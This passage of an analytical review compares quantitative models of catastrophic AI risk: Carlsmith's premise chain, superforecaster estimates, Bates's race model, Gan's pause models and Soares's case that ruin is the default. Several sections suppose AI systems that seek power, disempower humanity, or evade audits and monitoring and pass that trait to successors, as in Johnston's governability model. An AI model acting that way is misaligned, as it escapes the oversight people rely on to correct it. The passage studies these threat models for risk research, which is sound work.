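One of the six consequences in that model is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction, which is the closest to what other models call catastrophe. Three barriers could prevent it: a global emergency shutdown (70% chance of failure), emergency isolation of the AI (65%) and international enforcement (50%). The chance that all three fail is about 23%, so a 12.8% chance of losing control becomes a 2.9% chance of this outcome.

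Varying only emergency shutdown and isolation across their published ranges moves that 2.9% between 2.1% and 3.8%. Doing the same for the alignment techniques moves it between 2.6% and 3.2%. The model's estimate for the worst outcome in its diagram is therefore more sensitive to whether people can stop a system that has escaped control than to the alignment techniques, which the preprint ranked first among barriers. This agrees with Bates's finding on containment, although the two models share some sources.

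The preprint's conclusion about this half of the diagram is more optimistic than its arithmetic supports. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, describes the figure as conditional on losing control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. But its formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model. Without that multiplication, the published inputs give a sum of about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because several consequences can occur together and the formula adds their severities.

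### When misalignment spreads to the next generation

A better argument for the alignment view comes from a model in which alignment and correction affect each other. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, written mainly by David Johnston for the AI research group EleutherAI, concerns the AI labour that goes into building new AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, and the rest is uncooperative, meaning that it misbehaves in ways a sufficiently good audit would flag and tends to pass this trait on to its successors.

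Alignment difficulty enters the model as leakage, the rate at which cooperative developers produce uncooperative systems by accident. Leaving out a few terms, new uncooperative labour is:

(1 − share of misbehaviour fixed) × (leakage + self-propagation × existing uncooperative share)

Self-propagation measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central estimate is 1, meaning that neither has an advantage. The share of uncooperative labour that developers fix depends on how effective monitoring is against evasion. Cooperative labour improves the monitoring while uncooperative labour works on ways to evade it, so an alignment failure also makes the next one harder to correct.

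On the central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. Johnston calls anything above 10% high-risk and admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the central path under it:

- halving leakage, from about 6% to 3%
- making uncooperative labour about 30% worse at propagating itself
- tripling the monitoring effort
- fixing known problems about six times as fast

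Johnston concludes that leakage and self-propagation matter more than the contest between monitoring and evasion. Fixing problems faster has sharply diminishing returns. Even at extreme speeds, about 8% of the labour stays uncooperative, because developers can't fix problems they haven't observed.

The amount of correction needed also depends on how hard alignment is. At the central leakage rate, tripling monitoring is enough. Johnston also tried a leakage rate of 90%, chosen to match a published scenario of AI takeover, and found that even a 30-fold improvement in both monitoring and fixing left the uncooperative share just above 10%. If that is roughly right, a safeguard that works against occasional failures could be useless against constant ones. People who disagree about correctability may therefore be disagreeing about alignment without realising it.

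Leakage alone can't cause a catastrophe, though. With self-propagation switched off, central leakage produces an uncooperative share of only about 5%. Averting catastrophe on the central path also takes a smaller proportional change in self-propagation (30%) than in leakage (50%). The case for leakage rests on the range of values that Johnston considered plausible. Half the central leakage is well inside the range used in the simulations, while a 30% disadvantage in self-propagation is outside it.

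Johnston inferred the leakage figure from monitoring and audit results at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He took 2.5% as the observed rate of misbehaviour and assumed that developers see about half of it, which gives a true rate of 5%. He then assumed that leakage and suppression are currently in balance and solved for the leakage that would keep them there.

The calculation assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can propagate itself, which Johnston says is not true yet. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%, a much larger reduction than any of the four changes listed above would bring. Whether the faults in present systems survive into later ones is also a question close to the centre of the alignment view. A large uncooperative share is a reason to fear a takeover, but the model doesn't estimate the probability of one.

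### Forecasters who expect alignment to be hard and the risk to be low

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports a case in which forecasters who were relaxed about the risk did not expect alignment to be fairly easy. This counts against the view that people differ in how worried they are mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment will be.

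With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and put probabilities on its six premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. The table gives the median of their final forecasts for each premise. The product of these medians is about 0.2%, and the last column shows what it would become if the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's figure for that row's premise alone.

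| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters' product with Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.17% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.14% |
| Power-seeking failures | 65% | 25% | 0.54% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.50% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, the third of which is alignment difficulty. Multiplied together, their probabilities for these premises come to 42%, twice his 21%. But their largest disagreements with him were about what happens after deployment. His probability for disempowerment is eight times theirs, the widest gap as a ratio. The widest gap in percentage points, 55, is on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

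The superforecasters would be less worried if they adopted Carlsmith's view of alignment difficulty, so this premise cannot explain why their overall risk estimate is lower than his. Bates's less worried respondents similarly thought alignment would probably be hard but were more hopeful about containment.

Alignment difficulty accounts for some of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters if it is defined more broadly. Carlsmith's third premise is only that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Whether dangerous misalignment gets through testing and does serious damage also depends on the fourth premise, about which the superforecasters were far more optimistic. Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises gives 26% for Carlsmith and 14.5% for the superforecasters. That difference, a factor of 1.8, is still small beside the factor of eight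 on disempowerment.

These medians are a rough guide to what the superforecasters believed. Their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, about five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, but gave 80% to the APS systems in the first premise. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ enough for both answers to be possible, but wonders whether they justify so large a gap.

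He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower estimate, because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer on the final premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics. With that premise set aside, the largest disagreement about what would happen, measured as a ratio, is over disempowerment, which comes after alignment has already failed.

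## The view that timing and deployment pressure matter most

On this view, the risk depends mainly on when powerful AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, and how strongly competition pushes developers to use it before it is safe. Carlsmith's third premise concerns whether alignment is hard, but leaves open how long a hard problem would take to solve and whether developers would wait that long. A problem that takes researchers 20 years to solve puts the world in serious danger if companies release dangerous systems in five years, but may do no harm if they take 30.

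### Catastrophe and alignment as competitors

In 2023 Bates built a model around this question, comparing Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner. The runner, out-of-control AI, may fall at any hurdle, but if it clears them all it destroys humanity, however long it takes. Bates added two competitors. One is alignment, meaning a solution that reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero. The other is unrelated catastrophe, which covers nuclear war, pandemics, permanent totalitarian rule and the deliberate use of AI for mass killing. Whichever finishes first determines the outcome, so an asteroid that destroyed civilisation first would rule out its destruction by AI.

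Most of the inputs came from the 2022 survey, which had also asked for dates. Bates fixed the chance of clearing each hurdle at the respondents' average, drew the times at random from their answers, and ran thousands of simulated races in which AI always arrives by 2070. With the same probabilities in a plain chain, the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe was 9.8%. In the race it was 6.7%, about a third lower. (Counting catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, the plain chain gave about 18%.)

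The respondents' dates explain the drop. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment solved a few years too late. But about 20% of the responses put alignment first, and the simulation includes those cases in proportion.

Part of the improvement is illusory, because a world ruined by nuclear war in 2050 counts as one that AI did not destroy. Bates acknowledged that quite a lot of the probability had moved to other disasters. Bates also treated alignment as a single event on some date, but acknowledged that the work may come in stages, or may depend more on money and expertise than on time.

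Bates then moved AI's arrival date in the model from 2024 to 2070, which roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. Since 2024 has passed, only part of that range is still possible. Bates estimated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, but had little confidence in that figure.

### What a year of delay is worth

A simple illustration, which is not Bates's, shows what a halving over 46 years implies. Suppose that researchers solve alignment at a constant yearly rate, a, for as long as it remains unsolved. The chance that it stays unsolved for another D years is exp(−aD). If a delay pushes the whole approach to catastrophe back by D years and changes nothing else, then:

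delayed risk = original risk × exp(−aD)

For the risk to halve over 46 years, a must be ln 2 ÷ 46, or about 1.5% a year. At that rate a short delay achieves very little. One year would lower a risk of 6.7% to 6.6%. Higher rates make the same delay worth far more:

| Rate at which researchers solve alignment | Share of the risk left after 1 year's delay | Share left after 10 years' delay | Delay that halves the risk |
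|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 98.5% | 86% | 46 years |
| 5% a year | 95% | 61% | 14 years |
| 20% a year | 82% | 14% | 3.5 years |
| 70% a year | 50% | 0.1% | 1 year |

People who disagree about whether to slow AI down may agree about the danger but disagree about how quickly delay would reduce it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If each year of delay reduced the risk by 1.5%, most of it would remain after that decade, whereas a 20% annual reduction would remove most of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, leans towards the optimistic end of that range. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, he argued that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but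 that the current path does not allow enough.

The formula also assumes that researchers make progress at the same rate before and after the dangerous systems exist. If they can't make any progress without those systems, a is zero until AI arrives. Moving its arrival from 2024 to 2070 would then postpone the risk by 46 years without reducing it. Bates's result depends on the more hopeful assumption. Only one respondent expected alignment to be solved before AI was invented, but the test appears to keep respondents' dates for alignment fixed while moving the arrival of AI.

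If safety work goes faster once the systems exist, delay after they arrive helps more than delay before. With invented rates of progress of 1.5% a year before arrival and 20% a year after, one extra year between arrival and danger helps as much as about 13 years of delay before arrival. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a commentary on the technical plan behind the scenario, reconstructs a similar argument for slowing down late: more capable AIs can do more safety work, and researchers can study more powerful systems. The argument depends on the risk being fairly low until the slowdown, an assumption the commentary says the plan doesn't state.

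### From pace to probability

The delay formula needs a starting probability and a rate at which safety improves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives numbers from which a modeller could derive both. It proposes rules for slowing the leading American companies, including a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a monthly cap on the risk each company may run. Under the cap, companies would have to convince independent assessors that their safeguards were good enough, an arrangement the project calls a safety-case regime.

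To show how a cap might work, the project supposed that AI would need 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if takeoff happened at that speed. The safety-case regime would reduce this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The project offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

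It also translated the 40% into a risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, no longer than the full-speed takeoff. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a combined risk of 40% would imply a monthly risk of about 0.6% per company. The numbers are rough enough to allow for this difference, and they were clearly never meant as careful estimates.

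Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used them as targets for an economic model of two rival countries. In the model, the danger in any month is:

hazard = (danger of having the current system + danger per unit of improvement × speed of improvement) × exp(−safety knowledge)

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. An H of about 1.39 gives the 75% probability.

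Slower development spreads the same improvement over more months. The danger from the improvement does not change, but people spend longer living with each system. So if safety knowledge did not advance, slowing down would make catastrophe more likely. Delay helps in this model only because what researchers learn during it protects against every later system.

The model's figures have very different origins:

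| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed, one country | 75% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Chance under a safety-case regime | 40% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project, which Gan attached to a 12-month pause |
| Share of the hazard in the upper half of the capability scale | 75% | Gan's assumption |
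| Safety knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Fitted to produce the 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe if both countries race | 80% | Output |
| Same, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | Output |
| Same, if both pause for 12 months | 27% | Output |
| Same, if both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | Output |

The value of delay is largely an input to these models, so their outputs are weaker evidence for delay than they appear. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, then solved for the learning rate that would produce this drop. At that rate, researchers halve the danger of later systems every eight months. The rate is nearly 70 times the 1.5% a year that Bates's result implies, although the comparison is loose because safety improves gradually in Gan's model and all at once in Bates's.

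Gan compares ways of using computing power during a 12-month pause by the leading country. If companies give all their computing power to customers, the risk falls only from 80% to 71%. If they move the computing power from capability research into safety research, the risk falls to 29%. The delay is the same in both cases, so most of the benefit comes from what people do with the time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines what happens if the learning rate is lower. Nobody has measured this rate, which is how much protection a month of safety research provides. In the same scenario, the final system without any protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as a monthly risk cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, this would take at least 17.2 months. If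 a rival limits the total time to 30 months, the learning rate must be at least 57% of the fitted value. At half the fitted value, no policy could meet both the risk cap and the deadline.

The estimated risk also depends on what happens when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. Gan's main results assume that this country then ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping its rival. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk. If the slower country instead keeps developing AI until it also reaches the top, the same pause leaves a 79% risk. Changing this assumption affects the estimate more than changing the length of the pause by a year.

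Gan also tried a takeoff that lasts 36 months instead of 18, but refitted the model so that a full-speed takeoff still carried a 75% risk. We therefore can't use the result to tell whether a slower takeoff would be safer. The benefit of a pause does depend on takeoff length in the model, since a 36-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 10.3% with the longer takeoff, compared with 2.3% with the shorter one.

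### Slowing down with a rival behind

In these models, deployment pressure comes from fear of a competitor. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so the project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, but an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

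The project would prefer to spend that time late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. It criticises fixed shares of computing power because they gain most of their time early, when AI is less capable.

Gan's results favour the opposite choice if the rival keeps racing. When Gan ignores the rival, a monthly risk cap, which slows development mostly near the end, lowers the leading country's own risk from 75% to 65%. When Gan includes the rival, the cap raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that bars companies from using their newest models for AI research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader at high capability, where the rival can catch up and run the same dangerous systems with less safety research behind them. Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety research spread the delay more evenly and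 lower global risk to 41%.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the two countries would react. In Gan's model, the leader keeps to its rule and the rival never slows down. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and hopes that China might adopt similar rules. A late slowdown may still be the best use of limited time, but only if the country slowing down can notice a rival catching up and respond.

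### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The time available after AI arrives depends partly on whether AI research becomes explosive, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli tested which inputs decide this and examined whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computing hardware.

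Tadepalli's model has two conditions. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, must grow fast enough to stop the remaining human tasks from becoming a bottleneck. Efficiency, the amount of research that AI does with each unit of computing power, must also grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures the second condition with a ratio:

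efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The ratio must exceed 1, and the central estimate barely does, at 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 Monte Carlo draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

Tadepalli ranked the inputs by their first-order Sobol indices. An input's index is the share of the variance in the outcome that would disappear, on average, if people learned that input exactly and remained uncertain about the rest. The index was 45% for efficiency growth, 11% for growth in research inputs, and at most 2% for any other input. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance, and the remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and those inputs. No explosions occurred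 in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth had one.

The ranking reflects how much the published estimates differ. Doubling efficiency growth has the same effect on the efficiency ratio as halving the growth of research inputs. But Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02, a factor of almost five, while the range for research inputs covers a factor of less than two. Better measurements could therefore move efficiency growth out of first place even if AI research itself worked the same way.

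This tests one input to estimates of catastrophic risk. It addresses whether progress eventually accelerates, but not when the acceleration would start or how many months it would take to reach a dangerous level. The model also leaves out the computing power that developers need for training and for experiments, and either need could slow or prevent an explosion. If AI research does not become explosive, people may have more years to work on safety with capable systems available. Calculating how much those extra years would lower the risk of catastrophe would still require an estimate of how productive the work is.

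### Incentives that hardly anyone doubts

Premise models seem to contradict the view that deployment pressure matters most. In Bates's comparison of safe and dangerous simulated worlds, incentives were about the least important of the six steps.

That comparison measures what people would gain by learning whether the incentives are strong. The respondents' average probability that they are is already 97.2%, and raising it to 100% moves the product of their average answers only from 18.7% to 19.2%. But if governments could halve the probability that people have strong reasons to build and use such systems, the product would also halve, to about 9.4%. Nearly everyone agrees that the incentives are strong, so they explain very little of the disagreement about risk, even though the risk in the model is proportional to the probability of strong incentives.

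The real reduction might be smaller, because the chain leaves out dangerous systems that people build without a strong incentive.

Competitive pressure might matter more than Carlsmith's incentives premise alone suggests, because it also affects other steps in his argument. Companies that fear falling behind are more likely to find an unsafe system attractive enough to deploy, which bears on his third and fourth premises. They are also less likely to correct it after early accidents, which bears on his fifth. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement between competitors lowered each of premises two to five by a fifth of its value. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% would fall to 2.1%, whereas lowering only the incentives premise by a fifth would leave 4.1%. A test that varies one premise at a time would divide the effect of pressure among four premises and might not rank any of them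 first.

All this assumes that somebody can change the incentives. Gan models this as a game between two governments. Each prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but would gain most by advancing in secret while the other waits. They can sustain a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each gains from cooperating. Monitoring must intensify over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which would let a cheater advance faster. A rival that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need only 5.7 months two years later.

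With the payoffs Gan chose, the governments can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan had no evidence for how much each government values survival or strategic control, so these durations are illustrative.

They also assume milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario does. When Gan used the scenario's own risks, the governments could sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leading country would rather let its rival advance than restart its own programme, so its threat to respond to cheating would not be credible. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the governments gain less from a pause and almost immediately become unwilling to pay for the monitoring.

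## The view that the shape of the model matters most

Some of the largest effects in the timing models came from changes to their structure, such as when Bates turned a chain into a race. People who put structure first would expect this, because they think a model's steps and the rule that joins them determine how much any input can matter. In their view, a search for the dominant driver may only reveal choices that the modeller made before entering any numbers.

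### MTAIR's map

The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The report's map starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI. It then covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence (the project's term for very capable general AI), how quickly such systems might improve, whether training might give them goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control.

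Cottier, Daniel Eth and Sammy Martin describe the last part of the map in *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*. Misaligned AI needs three things to happen: the technology arrives, people fail to align it beforehand, and they fail to correct it as they go. That much is a chain like Carlsmith's. After that the map branches. On one branch, a single project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition, and uses it disastrously. On the other branch nobody gains such an advantage, and people lose control to many AI systems at once. This can happen in three ways:

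- The systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want until civilisation can't recover.
- Systems that seek influence take power from people collectively.
- The systems do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what people value.

The last of these doesn't require any technical misalignment, so it would remain possible even if alignment were completely solved. The people who control the leading project could also still cause the catastrophe themselves.

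Branching changes what an input can do. In Carlsmith's chain, raising any premise raises the risk. In outline, the risk on MTAIR's map is:

P = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Here d is the chance that somebody gains a decisive advantage, a is the chance of catastrophe if somebody does, and b is the chance if nobody does. With invented values of 30% for a and 20% for b, raising d from 20% to 80% raises the risk from 22% to 28%. If the values of a and b are swapped, the same change in d lowers the risk from 28% to 22%. So whether a decisive advantage raises or lowers the risk depends on the rest of the model. The speed of AI progress, which isn't one of Carlsmith's premises, appears in several places in the map. Faster progress leaves less time to correct a system, widens the leader's advantage and makes society more dependent on AI.

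The report's abstract gives no numerical sensitivity result. The project's software could accept probability estimates, but the team had not yet collected any from outside experts when it published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series that set out the map. It was still checking whether experts used terms in the same way. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explained their choices. The team had tried its methods only internally. It thought the map might prove more valuable than any numbers put into it.

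Cottier, Eth and Martin also listed faults in their part of the map. They thought its logic was too all-or-nothing. It left out worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems, and it also left out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. That last omission matters for the dispute about correctability, because nobody can use a model without recovery to show that recovery is important.

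### A spread of opinion on every premise

In 2023 the project published a working quantitative model, built in the visual modelling program Analytica. It covers Carlsmith's six premises rather than the project's whole map, and users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the people who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' estimates of the risk varied widely, with a median of 9.15%. Reviewers left a few entries blank because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. This was an objection to the shape of the model, which can't be expressed as a range of probabilities.

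For each premise, the modellers fitted a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers. They converted each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), fitted a bell curve to the results, and converted back, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The fitted distribution represents second-order uncertainty, here the spread of expert opinion about a probability. With this spread on all six premises, half of the distribution in one of the model's charts was below a 1% risk and a tenth was above 15%.

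Users could also give weight to arguments that don't depend on Carlsmith's steps. These included the argument that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one, the poor record of past predictions of extinction, the difficulty of forecasting technology, and the question of whether this century is likely to be the most important in history. Users decided how likely these "outside view" arguments made catastrophe, and how much weight to give them relative to the six premises.

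The weight given to the outside arguments can affect the estimate as much as a premise can. Suppose a user accepts Carlsmith's 5%, thinks the outside arguments support 20%, and takes a weighted average. Counting the premises three times as heavily gives 8.75%, and counting both equally gives 12.5%. If the user were instead certain that alignment will be hard, Carlsmith's figure would rise to about the same level, 12.8%. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the outside arguments more influence than the default did.

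### Why the median falls and the mean does not

In their main test, the modellers gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a spread of probabilities, with his original estimate as the median. They then widened all six spreads together, keeping the variance in log-odds the same for every premise. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% at the widest spread on their chart, but the mean barely changed.

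A chain with two premises shows why. If each has a probability of 50%, the risk is 25%. If instead the right probability for each premise is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and learning about one reveals nothing about the other, the risk is 81% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 1% in the remaining quarter. The mean is still 25%, but the median is 9%. Low values pull the median down, while a few very high products keep the mean up.

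The general rule is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the inputs vary independently, their covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The modellers thought the real covariances were probably not zero, but they didn't model them. The mean fell very slightly in their test because they held each premise's median fixed. It doesn't fall if each premise's mean is held fixed instead.

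The mean is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to know the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knows that a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed, and thinks both equally likely, should give heads a probability of 50%. The modellers therefore called the apparent fall in risk an illusion. This is a strong objection to reading Bates's results as good news, since the simulated forecasts had an arithmetic mean of 9.6%.

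Wider uncertainty does make an empty galaxy more likely in the work on the Fermi paradox that Bates drew on. That work concerns the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisation that people could contact, which depends on how much of the distribution for the number of such civilisations lies below one. Wider uncertainty moves more of the distribution below one.

Uncertainty about the inputs has the opposite effect if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires every step. If the same two uncertain inputs are the chances that two necessary safeguards work, the risk is one minus their product. With point estimates of 50%, the risk is 75%. Adding the spread leaves the mean at 75% but raises the median to 91%. In the first model, the same spread lowered the median and also left the mean unchanged.

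This reversal requires a different claim about the world, namely that one failure is enough for catastrophe. Rewording the premises is not enough. Restating Carlsmith's premises as claims that things will go well flips each fitted distribution but leaves the distribution of the total unchanged.

The modellers widened the uncertainty on all six inputs at once and looked only at the total, so their test can't identify which input matters most. Giving every input the same spread in log-odds would also have skewed any ranking. A small shift in log-odds changes a probability p by a proportion of roughly (1 − p) times the shift, so it moves a premise at 40% proportionally far more than one at 95%. For small spreads, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would each account for about 36% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk, and the last premise for about 0.2%. Those shares would follow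 from Carlsmith's central estimates, without any evidence that people are less sure about alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

### Six safeguards

Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance of survival is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the risk is 47%. Perfecting one safeguard lowers it only to 41%. A chain in which catastrophe needs six premises, each at 88%, starts from the same 47% but responds quite differently:

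| Change to one of the six inputs | Risk if catastrophe needs all six premises | Risk if survival needs all six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47% | 47% |
| Halve the chance that it goes wrong | 23% | 44% |
| Remove that chance | 0% | 41% |
| Make it certain to go wrong | 53% | 100% |

In the chain model, people need only one dependable way to break the chain. In the model with necessary safeguards, fixing one problem leaves five others, and halving the risk would mean raising every safeguard's chance of working from 90% to almost 96%. An analyst who tested improvements one at a time would therefore find that each of the six factors has a much larger effect on risk in the chain model than in the safeguards model.

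A single input can still dominate a model in which every safeguard is necessary. If one safeguard has a 50% chance of holding and the other five have 98% each, the risk is 55%. Perfecting the weak one lowers the risk to under 10%, whereas perfecting any other lowers it only to 54%. The claim that no input dominates therefore depends on the safeguards being about equally unreliable, as well as on all of them being necessary.

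Safeguards can also back one another up. Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that people working on AI safety have increasingly adopted "defense-in-depth", which starts from the premise that no single technique guarantees safety. If any one of the six safeguards were enough to prevent catastrophe, and their failures were independent, the risk would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The same six estimates of 90% can therefore give a risk of 47% if survival needs all the safeguards or 0.0001% if it needs just one. No change to a single estimate could close that gap, which is the best argument for looking at the model's structure first.

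### Soares's case that ruin is the default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, thinks the world resembles the case with six necessary safeguards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

His list of what has to go right falls into three groups. World conditions must allow some organisation to use AI to end the danger, and leave enough time to build and align a system first. Researchers must spot every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, largely without an AGI to study. And the organisation that reaches AGI first must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid leaking its technology.

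Soares called this a toy model and admitted that the requirements overlap, since a very good technical solution, for example, might make up for poor coordination. He also accepted that they are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore be a mistake, and adding requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

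This concession weakens the claim that no single assumption dominates. Soares said his whole argument could be overturned if humanity quickly becomes much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. If he is right, competence would dominate the results of a model that included it as an explicit input, even though it is not on his list.

Soares's list also has no item on whether people can stop a misaligned system after it starts to act. Bates found this question the most informative, but it couldn't rank anywhere in a model built from the list. A reader objected that Soares had assumed, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human scientific reasoning is poor compared with what is possible, and pointed to how quickly Go programs surpassed human players.

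### The charge against long chains

Soares criticized Carlsmith's method more directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith had already acknowledged that a longer list of premises can lower the final probability, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy, but Soares thought he had not corrected for it enough. If the answer to each of n steps is fairly uncertain, the final probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

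Soares tested the effect on his own estimates. For Carlsmith's three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of premises lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, whereas someone who answered 50% to every premise would go from 12.5% to 1.6%, a factor of eight. The number of premises apparently matters most for people whose answers stay near the middle of the scale, and much less for people willing to give extreme answers.

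He thought people should give extreme answers to the later steps, because if the first two steps of an argument have come true, whatever made them true probably makes the rest likely as well. He also thought that restating Carlsmith's premises positively didn't help, because the restated argument still lets humanity survive by any one of several routes. He wanted Carlsmith to compare it with an argument in which humanity survives only if several things all go right.

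He gave an example with three requirements for survival: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%), and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). These were not his own estimates. Multiplying these moderate-looking probabilities gives only a 22.5% chance of survival, just as multiplying the moderate probabilities in Carlsmith's chain gives only a small chance of catastrophe.

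### Replies about survival and warnings

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require many things to happen. Someone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark should multiply the probabilities of those events. The task is to work out how many steps an argument has. Carlsmith thought his had at least two and probably three, because AI could arrive without alignment being hard, and alignment could be hard without people failing at it. He also doubted that catastrophes outside his premises made up close to half of the risk.

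He agreed with part of the criticism, however. He was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over completely.

In his best reply, Carlsmith questions the word "need". Soares's example gives a 22.5% chance of survival only if humanity is certain to die when any of the three requirements fails. Carlsmith thought this certainty was plainly unjustified, since some people might survive short timelines, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If, for illustration, humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when any requirement failed, and was sure to survive when all three were met, its total chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%. This modest allowance for luck changes the model's structure and roughly doubles the chance of survival, even though the three original estimates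 stay the same.

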